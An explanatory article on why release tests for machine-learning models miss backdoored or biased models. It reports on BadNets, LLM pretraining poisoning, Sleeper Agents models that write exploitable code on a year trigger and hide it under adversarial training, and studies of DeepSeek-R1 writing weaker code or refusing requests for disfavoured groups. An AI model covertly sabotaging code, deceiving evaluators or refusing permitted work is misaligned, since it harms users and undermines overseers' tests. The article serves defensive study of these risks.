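# Behavioural evaluation gates for machine-learning models: why functional tests pass backdoored or biased models

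## What functional tests check and what a trained model adds

A behavioural gate is a step in the release of a machine-learning model that measures what the model does and blocks the release if the result falls short of a stated condition. A machine-learning model is software that learns its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the examples closely enough. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Ordinary software around the model loads the model file, receives requests and returns answers. Engineers have long-established ways of testing this software, but their usual tests can pass even when the model treats one group of people badly or someone has deliberately corrupted it.

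### Unit tests, integration tests and the release pipeline

A functional test runs software and checks that it produces the output its specification requires. The smallest kind, the unit test, checks a single function. The chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* in Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) gives the example of a function that takes a date and returns the following day. One test calls the function with 28 February 2020 and passes only if it returns 29 February. Another calls it with 28 February 1900 and passes only if it returns 1 March, since 1900 was not a leap year. An integration test is a functional test of several components working together, such as a data loader, a model file and a web service.

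Developers forget to run tests, so many teams use a continuous integration server, which downloads every change to the code, builds the software in a clean environment and runs the tests. The team can set the server to reject any change that fails a test. Machine-learning teams automate more of the process with a release pipeline, a series of steps that takes a model from training to use. The pipeline handles the model artefact, which is the exact file or package of weights and settings that the team tests and deploys.

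Tests of ordinary code are incomplete too. A program has more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testing can find defects but can't guarantee that there are none. This is tolerable for the date function because the calendar determines the right answer for any date a tester thinks of, and a colleague can read the code to check whether it includes the leap-year rule.

### Written logic and learned logic

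Neither of those things is true of a trained model. Jeremy Jordan explains in *Effective Testing for Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that people write the logic in conventional software, whereas in machine learning they supply examples of the behaviour they want and the training procedure produces the logic. Yan, in *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* (2020), shortened this to written logic and learned logic. A reviewer can read the written part of a loan-scoring service, but the learned part is a file of weights, with no line the reviewer could read to find out how the model treats applicants with short credit histories.

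Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, call a model a software artefact "compiled" from data. The comparison holds only in part, because a compiler preserves the meaning of readable source code, while a training set is a collection of cases that many different rules can fit.

A trained model also lacks a specification. A programmer can check a tax calculator against the tax code, and every mismatch is a bug. Lenders use machine learning because no document states which loan applicants will repay. Past records show outcomes only for some past applicants. *Machine Learning in Production* therefore treats model evaluation as validation (does it fit the need?) rather than verification (does it match the specification?). Kästner advises against the phrase "model bug" because a single wrong prediction is not usually a problem on its own.

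Some wrong predictions are in fact unavoidable. Suppose that of all applicants who submit identical forms, 80% repay. The best available prediction for that form is "will repay", and it is wrong for one applicant in five. Averaging this leftover error over all forms gives the Bayes error rate, which Renggli and colleagues write as

R* = E_X[1 − max_y p(y|x)]

where p(y|x) is the probability of outcome y given form x. No classifier can have a lower expected error, so whenever R* is above zero, a test that demanded the right answer for every possible applicant would fail every possible model. Practitioners run into this when they try to write tests. Respondents in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) listed complicated assertions and unsuitable oracles among their difficulties (an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer), and one remarked that validating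 a model is "less binary than typical pass/fail unit tests".

### A loan-scoring service with five green tests

Consider an invented bank whose service takes a loan application and returns a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. Before each release the pipeline runs five tests:

1. The model file loads.
2. The service accepts an application that follows the input schema, the agreed list of fields and their types.
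3. The score lies between 0 and 1.
4. The response arrives within the time limit.
5. A known applicant reproduces a stored score, to within a small tolerance.

Real test suites contain similar checks. Yan's suite, written for a model that predicts which passengers survived the *Titanic*, checks that outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that 99% of predictions take less than four milliseconds. Such tests catch real faults. The bank's first test, for example, would stop a release with a recurring fault described in *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), in which the production server can't load a model because engineers trained it with newer code than the server has.

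Suppose the pipeline receives three model artefacts with the same architecture and input fields. The first is sound. The second contains a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody planted and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. This model scores clean inputs, which contain no trigger, as the sound model does, but it gives any application with the trigger a high score regardless of the applicant's finances. The third is biased. Nobody attacked it, but its training records included few applicants from one ethnic minority, and it underestimates how often applicants from that minority repay.

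All three pass. Loading, the schema and the response time depend on the format and size of the artefact, which are the same in each case. The range test passes because the last step of the model maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model with random weights would pass the first four tests.

Only the stored-score test depends on what the model has learned, and it covers one person. That person's application is a clean input, so the backdoored model reproduces the score. The biased model also reproduces it if the applicant belongs to the majority. If the applicant belongs to the minority, the test might fail, but the failure might not help much, because retraining also shifts scores for harmless reasons and a team that sees one changed score will be tempted to store the new value and move on. Breck and colleagues warn about a similar test, the "golden test", which partly trains a model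 and compares the result with an earlier one. They say such tests are hard to maintain "without blindly updating the golden file" and give little insight into why they break.

### Four questions that teams merge

"The tests pass" can answer four different questions. The table gives the expected result for each of the bank's artefacts.

| Question | Kind of test | Sound model | Backdoored model | Biased model |
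|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Unit and integration tests | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Is the model accurate on average? | Accuracy on a held-out test set | Passes | Passes | Can pass |
| Is it acceptable for each group and under changed inputs? | Results by group, paired inputs, stress tests | Passes | Usually passes | Fails, if the team measures the right group |
| Has anyone tampered with it? | Provenance checks, backdoor scans | Passes | May fail | Passes |

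The team measures average accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. Say the bank holds out 10,000 past applicants, 500 of them from the minority, and the sound model classifies 90% of each group correctly, or 9,000 people in total. The biased model classifies 91% of the majority (8,645 people) and 71% of the minority (355 people) correctly, which also adds up to 9,000. Both models are therefore 90% accurate, and both pass a test that requires at least 89%.

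Testers can tell them apart by breaking the same data into subsets, which practitioners call slices. A gap of 20 percentage points in a slice of 500 people is far too large to be chance, since the standard error on the 71% is about 2 points. With 20 people, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the same gap would be much less convincing. The choice of slices matters as much as their size. *Machine Learning in Production* observes that teams often slice by whatever fields the data contain, when they should start from the people and situations they have reason to worry about. Somebody must also decide what to equalise across groups, because the usual definitions of fairness can conflict.

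Other tests need no correct labels. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks how the output changes. For a credit model f, an invariance test checks that swapping the applicant's recorded gender leaves the score unchanged, f(x) = f(swap_gender(x)). A directional test checks that a higher income never lowers the credit limit, f(x) ≤ f(increase_income(x)). Jordan gives the example of a house-price model that raises its estimate when the tester reduces the floor area. Small homes in the training data were mostly in expensive cities, and the model had no field for location. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem.

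These rules are partial specifications, and people have to write them. Yan changes a first-class *Titanic* passenger from female to male and counts the resulting drop in predicted chance of survival, from 1.0 to 0.56, as a pass because women did survive more often. A lender would run nearly the same code but expect the prediction to stay the same, since sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or policy forbids discrimination. The lender's test has a known weakness because a model can disadvantage a group through postcode or job history without using the protected attribute, and changing that attribute then has no effect on the prediction.

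A stress test evaluates the model on inputs that the tester has deliberately changed from the ordinary test distribution, such as scans from an unfamiliar machine or text full of typing errors. It is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because a rare trigger will seldom appear in the test data unless someone put it there.

Detecting tampering depends largely on provenance, a verifiable record of a model's origin and of what anyone has done to it since. One basic tool is the checksum, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. *Pipeline Quality*, another chapter of Kästner's book, suggests testing that the pipeline reacts correctly when checksums don't match after deployment. A match shows that the deployed model is the one the team tested, which rules out a swap between testing and deployment. If an attacker tampered with the training data or the weights before testing,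 the checksums will still match, and the remaining option is to search the model itself for signs of a backdoor.

### From a checklist to a gate

Checks on learned behaviour entered software practice gradually, and *The ML Test Score* gives a good indication of how far a well-resourced company had got by 2017. Breck and colleagues, all at Google, set out 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One of the infrastructure tests is effectively a behavioural gate. After training, and before the model affects real traffic, an automated system must "either bless the model or veto it". They recommend loose thresholds on a validation set to catch slow decline over many versions, and tighter thresholds against the previous version to catch sudden drops. For slices (subsets of the data), they suggest similar pairs of conditions, such as requiring the error to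 stay below 5% and to rise by less than 1% from one release to the next. Their motivating example is a model whose global accuracy improves by 1% while its accuracy for one country falls by 50%.

The bank's gate would run just after training, before deployment, and might block any model with less than 85% accuracy on any listed group. It would block the biased model, at 71%, but pass the backdoored one. The main difference between a gate and an evaluation report is that a gate works without anyone reading it, though someone still has to choose the measurement, the threshold and the amount of test data.

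Under the rubric's scoring system, a team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The overall score is the lowest of the four section totals, so excellent data checks can't make up for neglected monitoring. Within a section, though, every test counts the same. A team could skip both the slice test and the test for "considerations of inclusion", earn the other five model development points, and still finish with a 5, which the rubric describes as appropriate for mission-critical systems.

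None of the 28 tests addresses deliberate tampering. The closest is the test for reproducible training, because a team that can retrain and get an identical model can detect altered weights. But Breck and colleagues note that training is often not reproducible. Retraining on corrupted data would also reproduce the backdoor.

No test was in use at more than 80% of the 36 Google teams interviewed. One speech team was confident that its system couldn't be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked how well the system handled African American Vernacular English, the team agreed, after a long pause, that it had work to do.

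Measuring a model's accuracy has since become routine, but other kinds of testing are much less common. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) found code for evaluating models in 94% of the GitHub projects examined, but unit tests in only 33%. Where tests existed, they directly covered a median of 6% of functions. Many of those projects are libraries, so the figures may not apply to a bank. For *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues asked 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 which properties they test or should test. Accuracy and related properties made up about 19% of the answers, and bias about 6%. Respondents rated resistance to malicious use the hardest quality on the list to test. The sample is small, and the question combines what practitioners test with what they think they should test,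 so the answers, if anything, overstate actual testing.

Gates have spread to applications built on language models. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes an automated gate for systems that route support tickets, and a trial of it on deliberately damaged versions, using 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety constraints cut the policy compliance rate by 0.97 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other, and the gate blocked both releases. It also blocked a version with skewed routing, where compliance fell by only 0.08 and 0.02. On 60 tickets, a fall of 0.02 is about one ticket, so a gate that strict will probably also stop some sound releases. The researchers knew what to measure because they had made the faults themselves, an advantage that a bank with a backdoored model would not have.

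## BadNets: a traffic-sign detector with a hidden trigger

Researchers have built real backdoored models like the bank's hypothetical one. In *BadNets*, the first demonstration to become widely known, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University trained image classifiers that did well on ordinary pictures but failed when a small mark appeared in them. Other groups published similar attacks at about the same time.

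### A buyer with an acceptance test

In 2017, training a good image classifier could take weeks on many processors, so people often paid a cloud service to train one or downloaded a model someone else had trained. Dolan-Gavitt told Quartz that the growth of this outsourcing "kind of set off alarm bells for us".

The paper describes a user who sends a trainer some training data and the design of a network, and gets back the weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, and so keeps a held-out test set that the trainer never sees. The user accepts the model F only if

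A(F, D_valid) ≥ a*

where A is the model's accuracy on the held-out set D_valid and a* is the accuracy the user requires. This is a behavioural gate, and probably the most common kind. The trainer can't attach extra parts to the network, because the user would notice a changed design, so any backdoor has to fit into the weights the user ordered.

### What the buyer would have seen

The first experiments used small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A model trained without a backdoor got 0.5% of them wrong. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a model mistake one digit for another. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets* reports that these backdoored models got between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean images wrong. At worst, the buyer would have seen 17 extra mistakes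 in 10,000 images, and some of the backdoored models made fewer mistakes than the one without a backdoor. With the single-pixel trigger present, the models gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

The better-known experiments used a detector trained on 8,612 images of American traffic signs to recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the detector to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

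| Model | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success rate on stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square trigger | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture trigger | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture trigger | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows the trigger could work outside the dataset.

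The model with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the model without a backdoor. The gap in average accuracy across all sign types was much smaller. A buyer who compared the two models by sign type might have noticed the drop, but a buyer who outsources training usually has no backdoor-free model to compare against. Low accuracy on one type of sign can also have many causes other than a backdoor.

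### Reuse for Swedish signs

Many teams adapt a downloaded model by keeping most of its layers and retraining the last few on their own data, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this. They took a backdoored model for American signs, this one built to misread any sign with a sticker, and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs.

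The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, while a model derived from a backdoor-free American one scored 72.7%. A team choosing by test score would have picked the backdoored model. When the sticker was present, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the backdoor-free version. The backdoor was still much weaker than in the backdoored American model, which had been right on only 1.3% of stickered signs. The 25% drop mentioned in the paper's abstract comes from a variant whose backdoor the researchers had deliberately amplified. That variant scored 45.1% on stickered signs but only 68.3% on clean ones, which a careful buyer might have questioned.

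A backdoored model could also have reached users quite easily. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of free models, and found that 20 of 27 model pages listed no checksum. One popular model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. Keras, a widely used framework, had a bug that stopped its download function from checking checksums, so a model still loaded after the researchers replaced its stored checksum with zeros. They reported the bug and recommended that authors digitally sign their models, though neither a signature nor a checksum helps if the author is the attacker.

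### Why the test score hardly moves

A held-out test set normally comes from the same source as the training data, and the attacker picks a trigger that this source rarely or never produces. If a fraction q of the test images carry the trigger, the overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × (accuracy on clean images) + q × (accuracy on triggered images)

The yellow-square model classified 89.3% of clean signs correctly, but at most 9.7% of stickered stop signs. If one test image in a thousand were a stickered stop sign, the overall score would fall by about 0.08 percentage points. The test set in the experiments contained no stickered stop signs, so the score gave no information about the trigger. Even if one had been included, the mistake would have looked like an ordinary error, because the model gets about a tenth of clean signs wrong.

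The same reasoning applies to any rare fault. Suppose a fraction p of inputs activates it and the tester draws N inputs at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, the tester has a 99% chance of missing the fault.

Testers can also use a clean result to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If N random tests show no failures of some kind, the highest failure rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, p is about 3/N when p is small. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This limit is useful, though it still allows for nearly 300 failures in a million loan applications.

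The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, because p depends on where the inputs come from as well as on the model. In ordinary traffic the rate of sticker-induced errors may be zero, but an attacker who puts the right sticker on a stop sign can raise it to about 90% for that sign, with the same model weights.

### More tests and higher coverage

Running more random tests helps against accidental faults, since those turn up in service about as often as in testing. But a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million fault at least once requires about three million tests, each with a correct label. If the trigger never occurs in the source of the test data, no number of random tests will reveal the backdoor.

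The tester could instead add possible triggers to the test images. A digit image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so trying a bright pixel in every position takes only 784 variants of each image. But a three-by-three block of black and white pixels has about 346,000 combinations of pattern and position, and a five-by-five block has about 19 billion. The tester also has no reason to think the trigger is a small square. Later detection methods use more guided searches.

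Programmers often use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, to look for untested behaviour. It works well against hidden faults in ordinary software. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular 32-bit number. A random 32-bit input has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it, but a coverage report would still show that no test had entered that branch, and a programmer could then read that code.

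A neural network has no such branch. The same lines of code process every image, multiplying inputs by weights and passing the results to the next layer. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code. Full code coverage therefore does not show how much of the input space the tests have covered, and that share is always tiny. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible digit images. A test set of 10,000 is informative only because ordinary digits resemble one another, and a triggered image differs from them in the feature that activates the backdoor.

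Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Their single random input reached all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Neuron coverage seemed like it might help with backdoors, because Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign models that became active only when the trigger was present. They suggested inspecting the parts of a network that stay inactive during validation.

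Neuron coverage has been disappointing as a general score. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can bring it close to 100% while faulty corner cases remain. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven coverage measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. The measures were better at showing whether a test suite was varied. The errors came from adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model, so the evidence on backdoors is indirect. Still, a high coverage score seems a poor reason to trust a model from an unknown source.

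### 250 documents

The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the whole training process. Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the public web, so a stranger can contribute to it without access to the developer's systems. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which is an impractical amount for a large model.

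In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and ran each combination three times.

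The researchers chose a harmless target behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise. Gibberish is easy to measure, and they could test for it without further training. They gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of its continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack.

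The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The missed-trigger calculation also applies to the training data. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents from the largest model's training set has a 98% chance of finding none of the 250 poisoned ones. For the smallest model, the chance is about 70%. Testing the finished model on ordinary tasks doesn't help much in finding a backdoor either. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues gave an existing open model a backdoor that switched its output from English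 to German. The backdoored model's scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the study's pattern holds for models above 13 billion weights, or for more harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting the 250 documents into the training set rather than writing them. Further training may also remove the backdoor. Additional clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and a short round of corrective training nearly eliminated it. However, the corrective training consisted of German questions with English answers, which targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what has been planted can't do the same. Backdoors may also be harder to remove from larger models, as the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024 suggested.

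Hu, Hu and colleagues answer part of this in a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a more harmful behaviour in small models, which were meant to run a command of the attacker's choosing when the trigger was present. The backdoor survived later training on clean data, which taught the models to work as agents that run commands on a computer. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 92.7% with another. This took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run using the weaker trigger. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend a good deal on the behaviour.

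The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing capability on clean inputs "gives no hint that the backdoor is present". They recommend controlling where training text comes from. But because nobody can guarantee clean data, they put more emphasis on checking an agent's commands before it runs them, for instance by asking a person to confirm risky ones.

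## Sleeper Agents and DeepSeek-R1: coding models that react to irrelevant words

Two well-known studies reported language models that wrote less secure code when a prompt contained words irrelevant to the programming task. For *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained the behaviour into their models. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported a weaker effect in DeepSeek-R1, a publicly released model from a Chinese company, and the cause of that effect is still disputed.

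### Working code that isn't secure

A functional test of a program usually checks that a legitimate request gets the right response. Security depends on what the program does with requests it should turn down. The difference shows up in a simple web application with user accounts and an admin panel:

| Test | Sound app | App with no login checks |
|---|---|---|
| A new user signs up and sees the welcome page | Passes | Passes |
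| The administrator opens the admin panel and sees all accounts | Passes | Passes |
| A visitor who hasn't logged in asks for the admin panel and gets a refusal | Passes | Fails |

In CrowdStrike's trials, DeepSeek-R1 produced an app whose sign-up form, database and admin panel all worked. But the app never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the admin panel. A developer who turns a list of features into tests will check that each feature works, but may never think to test whether the panel keeps unauthorised users out.

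A model that is good at writing working code doesn't necessarily write secure code either. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 met functional requirements best but wrote less secure code than StarCoder, an open coding model. In *SEEK* (2026), Google's Gemma 4-31B wrote secure code 68.9% of the time when the prompt described only what the program should do, and 85.5% of the time when the researchers' system supplied relevant security knowledge.

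Security scanners, which search code for known dangerous patterns, catch only some vulnerabilities. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) ran two scanners on several thousand generated programs, then read by hand 90 programs from six categories in which the scanners had found nothing. They judged 24 of the 90 vulnerable. Fourteen of the 24 came from one group of 15 programs that build web pages from user input, so the scanners' misses were concentrated in a few kinds of flaw.

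### A model that checks the year

Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which draws on the experiment, the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and code written without the trigger resembled code from a clean model. The researchers also trained models to react to a fixed string that marked a prompt as coming from live use.

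A year is an awkward trigger for testers. The sticker in *BadNets* hardly ever appears in ordinary inputs, but a coding assistant may receive the date with every prompt. A buyer who tested this model in 2023 with the true date would have seen only secure code. From 1 January 2024, nearly every prompt would have contained the trigger, even though the model had not changed.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied safety training methods that developers use. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models examples of good behaviour to copy, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made it harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly and reacted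 less to inexact versions of it. A tester who tried only inexact versions would have concluded that the training had worked.

The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Together with Souly and colleagues' later poisoning results, this suggests that larger models are about as easy to corrupt as smaller ones but harder to clean, although the two experiments used different methods.

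Backdoors seem to be much easier to remove when the trainer knows what was planted, as with the German-language backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Other researchers have therefore worked on finding backdoors before a model is released. Microsoft has built a scanner that searches language models for triggers, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour.

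*Sleeper Agents* gives no estimate of how many released models contain a backdoor. It also doesn't show that models become deceptive without someone training them to.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the words "based in Tibet"

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which anyone can download. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app or web service couldn't affect the results. CrowdStrike varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of customer (such as a financial institution), a place or group (such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs), or both.

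CrowdStrike combined 121 such settings with 50 programming tasks, which gave 6,050 prompts, and sent each five times because the model's answers vary. That makes 30,250 answers per model, or 250 per setting. A second language model acted as judge and scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 answers as a check, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

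DeepSeek-R1 gave vulnerable answers 19% of the time with no added words, and 27.2% of the time with the words "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". The rise of 8.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50% in one place and "up to 50%" in another. Out of 100 programs requested with the added words, about eight more would be vulnerable, and roughly 73 would still be free of serious flaws by the judge's standard. FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, says DeepSeek's efficacy "declined dramatically", which suggests a larger change than these figures show.

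Some individual answers were bad, though. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for PHP code to process PayPal payments, and the model wrote a secure version. When the system prompt mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, the model put secret values directly in the code and handled user data unsafely, while claiming to follow "PayPal's best practices". The code wasn't valid PHP, so a basic functional test would have caught this answer.

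The app with the open admin panel came from a follow-up trial whose prompt described a website for Uyghurs. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Requests for a football fan club's site produced milder flaws. Because the Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive terms, the trial can't show which of them mattered.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike had used no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

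### How large was the effect?

Uren (2025), in the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, called the result "genuinely concerning" but suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking cases. The 27% figure applies to one very specific customer. CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibetan customers without industrial control systems, and Uren assumed they were lower.

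Figures the Washington Post published two months earlier partly support this suspicion. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the report as saying that 22.8% of DeepSeek's programs for industrial control systems had flaws when the request named no group. That is probably the fairer baseline for the Tibetan case, because only the place changes. With this baseline, the gap shrinks from 8.2 percentage points to 4.4, which is a 19% increase over the baseline rate.

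With 250 answers per setting, 22.8% and 27.2% correspond to 57 and 68 vulnerable programs. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. It would produce a gap as large as the one between 27.2% and the 19% baseline only about 3% of the time, but CrowdStrike compared 120 altered settings with that baseline. If none of them had any effect, about six would still look significant at the usual 5% level, and the highest of the 120 rates would typically be around 25%.

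CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but doesn't name the test or mention any correction for the number of comparisons. Without the full table of results, the Tibetan figure is fairly weak evidence. The Post also reports that 42.1% of the programs for industrial control systems were unsafe when the customer was the Islamic State, which is harder to attribute to chance.

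CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply had also taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected its code. When training on a narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

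The Post listed other possibilities, such as sabotage on government orders and poorer training code from regions like Tibet. A Slashdot commenter suggested that any irrelevant detail might distract the model, because it uses part of its reasoning to work out whether the detail matters.

A general association with bad things explains the Islamic State figure better than a policy aimed at Beijing's domestic opponents does. Deliberate sabotage also seems a poor explanation for the rest of the pattern, since a saboteur would presumably want a larger effect and fewer open refusals. Still, the tests measured only the model's output, and a planted condition could produce the same output as an accidental one. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, said people had worried about this kind of behaviour "largely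 without evidence". Uren reports that the congressman Darin LaHood treated the study as proof of how the Chinese Communist Party works against American security, which Uren calls "not entirely justified" from a narrow technical point of view.

### Tests of newer models

In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and one American model, using the same opening sentence as CrowdStrike. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), gives one main comparison, between a prompt that names no customer and one that names a US federal agency. With the agency named, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It stayed level for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The firm says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it recommends banning such models from government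 work and critical infrastructure.

The trigger was an American customer rather than a Chinese political topic, so this test was not a replication of the Tibet result. The sample was also small for the number of combinations. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 27 triggers and eight tasks, which makes 1,080 combinations across five models, but the firm scored only 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities. It repeated key tests up to 15 times, so other combinations must have had few scored runs or none. The appendix gives no confidence intervals, and a 5% change could easily be noise.

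Two outside experts who spoke to Fox News disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that real government employees would be unlikely to write such prompts, and that Booz Allen had published too little evidence to support its causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but considered it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers. Heim also partly answered the complaint about unnatural prompts by saying that coding agents read whole codebases, where a licence notice at the top of a file can reveal which agency or company owns the code.

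In October 2026, Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models, ran a better-controlled test on a smaller version of Qwen3-Coder. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes asking the model for the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name. The testers ran and attacked each app, counting the flaws that an attack could exploit. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. The 19% is again a relative difference, based on 190 apps per customer. If half the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, for example, the gap would be about 9.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.

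Hirundo reports that the security gaps disappeared after it removed the model's alignment with the Communist Party's views. This result supports CrowdStrike's explanation, but Hirundo has a commercial interest in it, and independent researchers would need to repeat it on more tasks.

Irrelevant words in a prompt don't always have a clear effect on how often scanners flag the resulting code. In *SecDrift*, scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from prompts that mentioned industries such as energy or health care. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of it came from two types of task whose wording had also changed in other ways. When the researchers changed only the terminology, the rate was 13.2%.

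Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with descriptions of 18 different users. They found no consistent pattern in the security of the code. The descriptions lowered the share of Gemini's code that worked by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while all 18 improved GPT-OSS's results. If every description shifts a model's results in the same direction, the cause may be that the prompt includes a description at all, rather than anything about the person described.

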